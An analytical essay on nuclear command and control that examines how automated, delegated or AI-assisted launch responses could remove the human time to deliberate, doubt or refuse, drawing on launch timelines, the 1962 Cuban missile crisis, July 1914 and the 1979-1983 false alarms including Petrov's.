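# Automated and delegated military responses in nuclear crises, and the human pause they could remove

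## Who can order a nuclear strike, and where a machine could take over

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president makes the final decision. The Japan Times (2017) described a scenario in which a military officer wakes the president at 3 a.m. and reports that early-warning systems, the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches, show 100 Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on their way. The missiles would arrive in 30 minutes or less. Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who later worked on nuclear disarmament at Princeton, estimated that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles at Russia.

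A warning of nuclear attack could be false. A president with ten minutes to respond can at least ask officers how sure they are, and can decide to wait. Several past crises stopped short of war partly because someone had time to think, doubted what the instruments showed, or would not take responsibility for the order. These safeguards might be lost if a government let a computer fire missiles as soon as satellites and radars both indicated an attack, or gave a general written authority in advance to fire if the White House did not answer.

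The *human pause* is the interval between a warning or provocation and the response, in which a person can deliberate, doubt or refuse. Deliberating means gathering information and weighing alternatives, which can take minutes or days. Doubting means treating a warning as possibly wrong, often because evidence from outside the warning instrument does not fit it. Refusing rests on responsibility, the knowledge that one will have to answer for the order. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, an officer with only two minutes can still doubt a screen, while a cabinet may deliberate for two weeks without questioning what its staff told it on the first day.

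### From sensor to launch

All nine nuclear-armed states must decide how far to concentrate the authority to launch, and Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, sketches a general framework for that decision. The American system is unusually well documented. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, dates the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support that decision. The president does not need the agreement of the military or Congress to order a strike. The Congressional Research Service thinks officers who questioned whether an order was legal would be more likely to start a discussion and get the order changed than to refuse it.

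*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. The two most important commands in the early stages are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack from the air and space, and Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket exhaust and send the data to the warning centres |
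| By 4 | Assessment | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–10 | Conference | Officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach; the head of Strategic Command briefs the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | Decision | The president deliberates; ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 17–20 | Authentication and order | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon's war room sends the order |
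| 20–22 | Execution | Crews check the order's codes, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Launch | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Impact | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | Submarine launch | American submarines begin to fire |

Satellites and radars can be used to check each other because they work on different physical principles, so a fault that causes an error in an infrared camera should not cause the same error in a radar. But the radars detect an ICBM only about ten minutes after launch, by which time the president may already be deciding how to respond. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under that pressure could order a launch before the radars have reported.

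Estimates of the time for the decision itself differ. Blair's timeline leaves about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service reports less than ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that an attack is under way. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six. The estimates probably differ because they make different assumptions about how fast the earlier steps would go, which nobody has timed in a real attack.

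Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time, roughly 15 minutes. Blair's other steps take about that long even if the president doesn't deliberate. It takes ten minutes until he has heard the options, and another five from his choice to the first launch. Unless the staff hurried or skipped something, the warheads would land before the United States launched its missiles.

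ICBMs can launch within about two minutes of receiving the order. Submarine-launched missiles take longer, 12 minutes according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and about 15 according to Knight-Boyle. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and two crews are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three refuse. The crews have almost no way of knowing why the order came. In Knight-Boyle's account, only the senior officers at the command centre, and probably the head of Strategic Command, would know enough to challenge it.

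All this haste comes from one option, *launch on warning*, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It is meant to use the ICBMs before the attack destroys them in their silos or cuts the president off from his forces. Many American sources call this "launch under attack", but *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses that phrase only for a response after the first detonations. A state with a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can instead absorb the attack and respond later. The US capability rests largely on submarines at sea. Washington deliberately leaves it unclear which option it would choose.

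Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, that a president is not forced to decide in minutes and can always hold fire and keep gathering information. They would still keep the option to launch promptly, because it complicates an attacker's plans and because waiting might in some circumstances leave the country worse off. Blair thought the president had less freedom in practice, because a procedure built for speed might lead a president to order "retaliation" for a false alarm. These positions are compatible, since the rules permit waiting but it is an open question whether a frightened president facing a countdown would wait.

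Many nuclear decisions would allow more time. Chambers and colleagues distinguish windows of minutes from windows of hours or a few days, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, allows for weeks in some scenarios. A government that hands over the response therefore gives up a few minutes of rushed human judgment in a launch-on-warning emergency, but in a slow crisis it may give up days in which leaders could bargain and reconsider.

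### Delegating, automating the response, automating the advice

Arguments about "automating" nuclear weapons often run together three changes that affect the pause in different ways.

Under *pre-delegation*, a government authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, typically so that an attack on the capital cannot prevent retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that past reforms and the president's sole authority aimed to keep rogue commanders from launching without permission. Pre-delegation works against that aim. The pause remains, because a subordinate still has to decide and can doubt and refuse, but that person may see less of the evidence and cannot ask the other side what is going on.

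A government can set up an *automated response*, a military action that a system carries out when set conditions are met, with no further human decision. People decide on the conditions in advance, and nobody is in a position at the moment of launch to notice that events differ from what those people had in mind. Some systems combine automation with delegation. According to most of the accounts that Horowitz (2026) draws on in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Soviet Perimeter system would have detected a nuclear attack and, if the General Staff did not respond, passed launch authority to local commanders. Automation threatens the human pause much less when it starts after the decision has been made. Horowitz notes that the American system for distributing launch orders worked automatically once a human had activated it.

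A government can also automate only the advice and leave the decision to a person. A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a person who decides. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives the example of Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for NORAD's operators. The human pause formally remains, but it could shrink in practice if people trust the output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

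Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put artificial intelligence (AI) directly into its nuclear command systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that narrow AI tools already played supporting roles in these systems, and they read Strategic Command's recent statements as a sign of growing momentum. The two accounts seem to differ largely because Mishra and Reiner count decades-old rule-based software as AI. Shanahan is more worried about AI in intelligence and surveillance systems outside the nuclear chain, which can shape what a leader believes without the leader knowing that any AI was involved.

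The usual terms for these arrangements describe the person's role in the decision. With a *human in the loop*, the action cannot happen until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. If the person hesitates, falls asleep or cannot be reached, a system with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. The terms don't cover how much time or information the person has. A president who approves a strike after two minutes and one briefing is as fully "in the loop" as one who has thought about it for a week.

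The kind of software also matters. Much of the older kind follows fixed if-then rules. For instance, a programmer might specify that a heat source above a certain brightness, moving in a certain way, counts as a missile launch. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why. According to Mishra and Reiner, missile early warning relies on such software to identify launches and pass them to human operators for validation, and planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could inspect and verify. In *machine learning*, an algorithm instead extracts patterns from examples the programmer supplies, and it may find regularities that nobody thought to write down. But there are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so, as Horowitz observes, developers would have to train such a detector on simulated ones. A mistake in the simulation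 could then become a mistake in the detector, and engineers would have no written rule to check for it.

That does not make the older software safe, because fixed rules fail in cases their designers did not foresee. The Soviet system that reported a non-existent American attack in 1983, which the watch officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be a malfunction, used no machine learning.

### The argument, and what would refute it

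The case against automated and delegated responses comes down to this:

1. Past crises ended without nuclear war partly because people had time, doubted what they heard and felt answerable for the order.
2. Automated or delegated response removes or weakens at least one of these.
3. Nothing else in the system replaces the loss.

Therefore such systems raise the risk of war.

A list of narrow escapes does not establish that past crises ended without war partly because people had time and used their own judgement. That causal claim would fail if the records showed that other checks would have caught the false alarms anyway, or that the leaders involved were never going to fight and would have stopped just as surely with less time. It would need to be much weaker if time and personal judgement had pushed crises towards war about as often as away from it. Chambers and colleagues give one reason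 for caution, listing groupthink, bad assumptions and information overload as sources of miscalculation alongside time pressure. Extra minutes alone do not fix any of those first three. The word "partly" makes the claim hard to refute completely, so the useful question for each case is how large a part time and judgement played.

Whether handing over the response damages the pause depends on the design. A system would not damage it if people kept as much time, doubt and responsibility as before, or gained more. Horowitz thinks that faster recognition of a launch could give the person deciding more time, and Hays makes a similar point that clearer warning data might permit longer conferences among more people. Delegation to a subordinate would also preserve the pause if the subordinate saw the same evidence as the president and felt just as answerable. These arguments are strongest for automated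 advice and weak for a machine that fires on its own, because nobody is left to deliberate or refuse at the moment of launch.

A defender of such a machine has to argue instead that other benefits make up for losing the human pause. Better sensors might produce fewer false alarms. Guaranteed retaliation might deter attacks that an uncertain human response would invite, or relieve the pressure on a leader to launch on warning. Horowitz mentions that people can be tired, angry or badly trained, and removing them would prevent their mistakes as well as their corrections. Evidence that such gains outweigh the loss of the pause would refute the claim that nothing replaces it.

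A government that rejects automation may still keep launch on warning, which leaves the president only a few minutes to choose. The conclusion therefore also depends on an automated or delegated system being worse than that. There is little direct evidence on AI in nuclear forces, and Horowitz doubts that it supports even a weak empirical claim about the effect on stability. Most of the evidence that can test the premises comes from past crises, older systems that delegated or automated part of the response, and experiments.

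## Time to deliberate: October 1962 and July 1914

Time helps a government deliberate when its advisers use it to think of new options, when some of them change their minds, or when they find out what the other side would accept. If they spend two weeks defending what they wanted on the first day, they have not deliberated and have only postponed the decision. Historians can check transcripts and minutes to see how advisers used the time.

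The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is unusually well documented. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites, and President John F. Kennedy learned of the photographs on the morning of 16 October. He called in a group of advisers, later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), and secretly taped many of its meetings. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

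### From an air strike to a blockade

In the JFK Library's transcript of the first meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the United States could either bomb the missile sites without warning or alert its allies and Khrushchev and give everyone a chance to back down. Most of the discussion was about bombing. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, insisted that any air strike come before the missiles were operational. He thought it would also have to hit airfields and possible warhead stores, and might kill two or three thousand Cubans. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted complete surprise. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon argued that the Soviet Union was less likely to react to a quick strike than to a long public build-up.

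Towards the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning an air strike on the missile sites. He left open only whether to bomb more widely or invade. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asked whether Kennedy had definitely decided against a political approach, and another adviser, apparently Taylor, answered that they would develop both.

Several people at that meeting mentioned a blockade, but mainly as an addition to bombing, to keep more missiles from arriving. Over the next four days it became an alternative to bombing. Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* reports that after the meeting the Pentagon analysed a quick strike while the State Department studied how to act without losing the support of allies. Kennedy also began to worry about Berlin, where Western troops held half of a city deep inside communist East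 Germany. He told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that if the Soviets seized Berlin in reply to a strike on Cuba, his only remaining option would be to fire nuclear weapons. The History News Network quotes the air force chief, General Curtis LeMay, answering that there was no choice except direct military action.

By 20 October the advisers were split between a blockade and an air strike. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record that McNamara argued for a blockade followed by negotiation, and said America would have to offer something in return, such as removing its own missiles from Turkey and Italy. Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs wanted an air strike. McNamara replied that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Rusk now favoured the blockade. Attorney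 General Robert Kennedy first called this the last chance to destroy the missiles, and later proposed starting with a blockade and striking only if the Soviets kept building.

Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the military to be ready to strike within days. One reason was that he would soon know whether work on the missiles had stopped, which would help him choose the next move. He also knew that waiting was risky, because the CIA had just reported that sixteen missiles could be fired about eighteen hours after a decision to do so, and that about fifty would be operational by mid-December.

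Kennedy might not have bombed Cuba even if he had been forced to choose on 16 October. He had arranged another meeting for that evening, and people say "certainly" about plans they later drop. Still, he had named a course of action and told the Pentagon to prepare for it, and four days later he chose a different one. The extra time did not always make him more cautious. On 20 October he wanted any strike limited to the missiles. The next day, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he agreed after hearing General Walter Sweeney, who would have run the air attack, that it should probably hit Soviet-built fighters and bombers as well. Sweeney also admitted at that meeting that some missiles would probably survive.

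### The decision in Moscow

Khrushchev had much less time at the start. The Presidium, the ruling body of the Soviet Communist Party, met at 10 p.m. Moscow time on 22 October, knowing that Kennedy would make a major announcement about Cuba four hours later but not what he would say. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), a set of terse notes by the senior party official Vladimir Malin, records Khrushchev telling his colleagues that he had wanted to intimidate the United States, not start a war. He feared that the Americans would attack, the Soviets would respond and the fighting would grow into a large war.

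The Presidium considered announcing a defence agreement with Cuba, or letting the Cubans claim the weapons as their own. It also discussed using tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons against an American landing, while holding back the longer-range missiles. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky advised waiting until 1 a.m., because acting sooner might give the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons. The text of Kennedy's speech arrived at about that time and announced a blockade, not an invasion. The meeting broke up and resumed at ten the next morning, when the Presidium recalled ships still far from Cuba. It let four submarines continue and sent the *Aleksandrovsk*, a freighter loaded with nuclear warheads, to the nearest Cuban port.

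Historians disagree about who persuaded the Presidium to wait. Fursenko, in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, credits Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Presidium member, with calming Khrushchev and discrediting Malinovsky. But in Malin's notes, the advice to wait comes from Malinovsky himself. On either account, waiting a few hours was enough for the Soviet leaders to read the speech before they made any nuclear decision.

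By 25 October Khrushchev had begun to look for a way out of the crisis. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962) records his proposal to withdraw missiles in exchange for an American promise not to attack Cuba. He argued that "if we fire, they will also fire", and described the withdrawal as a fallback position rather than a surrender. Separate notes on the same meeting, the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), add that he would let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling. Everyone present agreed, but Presidium members seldom opposed Khrushchev openly, so their agreement is weak evidence of debate. He may have done most of the deliberating alone.

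Two days later Khrushchev asked for more. According to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he had come to doubt that the Americans would invade, and thought the Soviet Union would win if they also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan. In this case, time to think made a settlement harder because Khrushchev used it to increase his demands.

### Two letters and a secret promise

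Washington therefore received two different offers. The summary accompanying the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* describes the letter of 26 October as a vague proposal to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast the new demand about Turkey, and a second letter followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* recounts that the CIA attributed the change to pressure on Khrushchev from hardline colleagues. In Malin's notes, however, Khrushchev proposes the new terms himself and the others support him, so ExComm was deliberating with a mistaken view of its opponent.

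Most of the committee feared that giving up the American missiles in Turkey under pressure would unsettle America's allies. President Kennedy was more willing to trade. Blanton (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, quotes him on 27 October saying that an invasion of Cuba would be hard to justify if a deal over Turkey could have removed the Soviet missiles instead. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States would publicly promise only not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy privately added that it would remove its missiles from Turkey once the Soviets had dismantled theirs in Cuba, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret and unwritten.

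Kennedy may have had another concession ready. Rusk said in 1987 that the president had Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, standing by to get the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it as someone else's idea. Blanton treats this as evidence of how far Kennedy would go to avoid war, but notes that the editors of the Kennedy recordings doubt the story.

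The secret promise may have made Khrushchev's retreat easier to accept without causing it. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) records his decision to dismantle the missiles before it records Dobrynin's report of the promise. Khrushchev was also frightened by then, and told the same meeting that he had given orders to retaliate if the Americans attacked.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (Kornbluh, 2022) describes how the Kennedy brothers hid the trade. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had cut an explicit reference to it from Robert Kennedy's memoir. So for about 25 years, people drew lessons from a crisis in which the Soviets seemed to have given way to American firmness, without knowing what the Americans had given up.

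### What an early attack would have risked

American planners assumed that the long-range missiles in Cuba had nuclear warheads, but they wrongly discounted the possibility that Soviet troops there also had tactical ones. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 98 tactical warheads. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, twelve were for short-range Luna rockets and six were bombs for aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives a total of 158 warheads of all types by the time of the blockade.

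The *Aleksandrovsk* brought 44 of the cruise-missile warheads about a week after ExComm first met on 16 October, so 54 tactical warheads were on the island at the time of that meeting. The Americans had also underestimated the number of Soviet troops. McNamara told the meeting of 20 October that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, when the real figure was almost 43,000.

An air strike alone might not have led the Soviets to use these weapons. But McNamara expected a strike to lead to an invasion, and he told Kennedy on 21 October that the first troops could land within seven days of the first bombs, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). According to the National Security Archive, Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons against a landing. General Anatoly Gribkov,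 who helped plan the deployment, said that Malinovsky had orally authorized commanders to do so. But Malinovsky never signed the written order, and historians still dispute what the commanders could do without Moscow's approval. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Crisis Lasted 59 Days, Not Just 13* (2022) reports that General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, later wrote that only madmen could start a nuclear war, which suggests that at least one senior officer would have been reluctant to use them.

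Delay gave Khrushchev time to tighten his control, which makes an early American attack look especially dangerous. On 22 October Malinovsky told the Soviet commander in Cuba to prepare to repel an invasion, but excluded the nuclear warheads from the order. On 27 October he expressly banned the use of tactical nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. An attack in the first week would have come before either order, when the commanders had only what they remembered being told before they left home.

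Thirteen days of deliberation did not uncover the greatest danger of invading Cuba, which was that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons. On 26 October CIA director John McCone pointed to a photograph of a Luna launcher and raised the possibility of such weapons, but no one confirmed it. The next day the Soviets moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantanamo. American intelligence listed them as unidentified artillery, according to the History News Network's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo Naval Base*, and the Joint Chiefs recommended an invasion that same day. McNamara learned of the short-range warheads only in 1992, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Kennedy avoided this danger because he was already reluctant to invade for other reasons.

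### July 1914

European governments nominally had more time than Kennedy did. Five weeks passed between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria on 28 June 1914 and the outbreak of general war. Austria-Hungary spent much of that time secretly preparing an ultimatum to Serbia, which it blamed for the murder. It delivered the ultimatum on 23 July, so most of the five weeks had passed before the governments on the other side knew what they had to respond to. It timed the delivery so that the French president would be leaving Russia and the two allies could not easily confer, and it gave Serbia 48 hours to reply.

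Once the armies began to mobilize, the crisis sped up. Mobilization meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail, on timetables the general staffs had already drawn up. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilization, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and settled for mobilizing against Austria alone. His generals objected that a partial mobilization would disrupt a general one if he needed it later, and on 30 July he gave in and ordered general mobilization. His chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it again.

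Germany's plan left even less room for delay or change. To fight Russia, Germany would first attack France through Belgium, and it had to take the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilizing. On 1 August Wilhelm came to believe that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

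A. J. P. Taylor, in *War by Timetable* (1969), argued that mobilization plans dragged Europe into a war its statesmen had not intended. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), blamed German leaders for knowingly risking war in pursuit of power. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that the leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that mobilizing would probably mean war, and that their generals did not rush them into it. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), divided responsibility among several governments.

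The main question is whether the plans prevented a leader who wanted to stop from doing so. The tsar's cancellation on 29 July is evidence against Taylor, since it shows that a ruler could recall even a general mobilization. Wilhelm's argument with Moltke is the best evidence for Taylor, but it came after Wilhelm had signed the German mobilization order, and the British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding. I think Trachtenberg's account fits these events better than Taylor's.

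The timetables were still dangerous, because German mobilization led straight into an attack on Belgium. Germany had no equivalent of Kennedy's blockade, a forceful step after which it could stop and see how the other side reacted. Leaders chose to mobilize, but the plan had already fixed much of what would follow.

### Luck, preparation and missing cases

On 27 October 1962 a U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed more than 300 miles into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles. On the same day the Soviets shot down another U-2 over Cuba, and American ships harassed a submarine with a nuclear torpedo aboard. Kennedy could easily have handled the diplomacy just as well and still ended up in a war. According to *Defensive, Not Aggressive* in the London Review of Books, the historian Serhii Plokhy thinks only the narrowest of flukes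 prevented one.

But luck and deliberation are compatible explanations. Luck helps explain why no fighter fired a nuclear missile over Alaska, but not why Kennedy offered to remove the missiles from Turkey. A stronger version of the objection is that deliberation itself requires luck, because something can go wrong on each extra day of a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each day carried an independent 1 per cent chance of an accident that led to war. The risk over thirteen days would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12 per cent. Waiting would still be better if an early attack carried a higher risk than that. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*.

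Fear of nuclear war probably led Kennedy to look for an alternative to an air strike, and he had several days to find one. In The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, Plokhy says the crisis did not become a shooting war because both leaders dreaded the use of nuclear weapons. Fear might therefore explain the outcome better than time does, and perhaps they would have backed down just as surely in an hour. But on 16 October Kennedy still leaned towards an air strike, even though his advisers were already discussing the danger of general war.

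Time also lets governments prepare to fight. At a Joint Chiefs meeting on 16 October, the air force's representative warned that waiting until the missiles were ready could touch off nuclear war, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. He was right that the delay would strengthen the Soviet position. By 27 October the Soviet missile division could fire from all 24 of its launchers, while American forces were preparing to bomb and invade. Kennedy could keep those forces waiting while he negotiated, whereas German mobilization in 1914 was the start of the attack. Preparation therefore harms deliberation most when a government cannot hold its forces ready without using them.

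The hardest objection to answer is that no crisis between nuclear powers has yet ended in nuclear war, so every leader in those crises looks, in retrospect, to have had enough time. If deliberation sometimes pushed leaders towards nuclear war, the historical record would not yet include the cases that proved it. This rules out using past crises to calculate how much safety an extra day adds.

But selection cannot account for changes within a single crisis. Between 16 and 20 October, Kennedy's advisers turned the blockade into an alternative to bombing, and the evidence comes from recordings and minutes made before anyone knew how the crisis would end. July 1914 adds a case that did end in war. Its leaders had weeks, but they spent most of that time on secret preparations and left only days for bargaining.

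## Doubt about a warning: false alarms from 1979 to 1995

A president with ten minutes to answer a missile warning has no time to look for new options or find out what the other side would accept, as Kennedy did in October 1962. But he and his officers can still doubt the warning, and they had good reason to do so several times between 1979 and 1995.

Doubting warnings was routine work at NORAD. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at unusual data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. According to a White House list of emergency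 notifications published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference as soon as NORAD reported medium or high confidence in an attack.

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, and had never held a missile attack conference. There were so many routine conferences partly because engineers kept the infrared satellites sensitive so as not to miss a real launch. Other sources of heat can look like a rocket's exhaust to these satellites.

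Of the four more serious alarms, two began with real objects and two began inside NORAD's own computers. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call about this alarm and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine-missile exercise produced one track that seemed to point at the United States.

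### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a huge Soviet attack, numbering 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning appeared in several places at once, so it did not look like a fault in one display.

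The screens were showing a simulated third world war. The U.S. Space Force says the simulation was running on an off-line backup system as part of a planned test of new warning software. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the test data had got into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists still repeats that account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation software was already running on NORAD's computers and its output moved to the warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the air force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused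 it.

Programmers had designed the picture to look like a real attack, so nothing in it gave the officers a reason to doubt it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. By then missile crews were on their highest alert and bomber crews had boarded their aircraft. NORAD also sent up ten fighters, and the plane from which a president would run a nuclear war took off without the president.

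It is unclear how soon NORAD rejected the warning. Its briefers told Senator Gary Hart that officers had thought it very probably false almost from the outset. But the National Security Archive later reported that eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The briefers were defending their command to a senator who was investigating it, so their version deserves less trust. If NORAD did reach that conclusion, the organisation responsible for assessing the warning believed it when people elsewhere rightly doubted it.

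### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Some minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that it then showed 220 ICBMs as already landed.

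NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their computers were sending.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different data. Despite these good reasons for doubt, the response continued for a while. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which the senators say was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step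 set off others. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that afternoon, places it below that level. SAC's duty officer was following an instruction to alert the crews on *any* indication of attack, so he had little more discretion than an automated system would have had. SAC later changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors.

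The most famous story about these alarms is probably dated to the wrong one. Robert Gates, a White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, but *False Alarms on the Nuclear Front* (2001), by the physicist Geoffrey Forden, says the November alarm began at 8:50 in the morning. The June alarm fits the hour, and it fits the figure 2,200, which consists of twos and zeros. But it does not fit the figure 250, and Gates blamed an exercise tape, which was the cause in November, so he may have merged the two events.

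Whatever the date, Brzezinski hardly doubted the warning in this story. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, but he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. The Arms Control Association writes that he was about to recommend immediate retaliation. He changed his mind because of a report about the other sensors.

### What Petrov reported

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the new Oko satellites, which monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket exhaust. The system reported one ICBM launch and then four more. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers had not allowed for, and the system misidentified it as exhaust.

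Physics Today lists the reasons Petrov later gave for deciding that the alarm was false. He thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not with five missiles, and he did not trust the satellites. The ground radars also showed nothing unusual, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from America would have taken some minutes to come within the radars' view. Petrov had to make his judgement before then, and he described it partly as a hunch.

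Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. The Arms Control Association says he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for the Washington Post and tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), says he telephoned his superiors to report a false alarm. Hoffman's version is more reliable because it comes from long interviews with Petrov and describes the call itself. Petrov's superiors therefore knew there had been an alarm. He refused to confirm it, a judgement his post required him to make.

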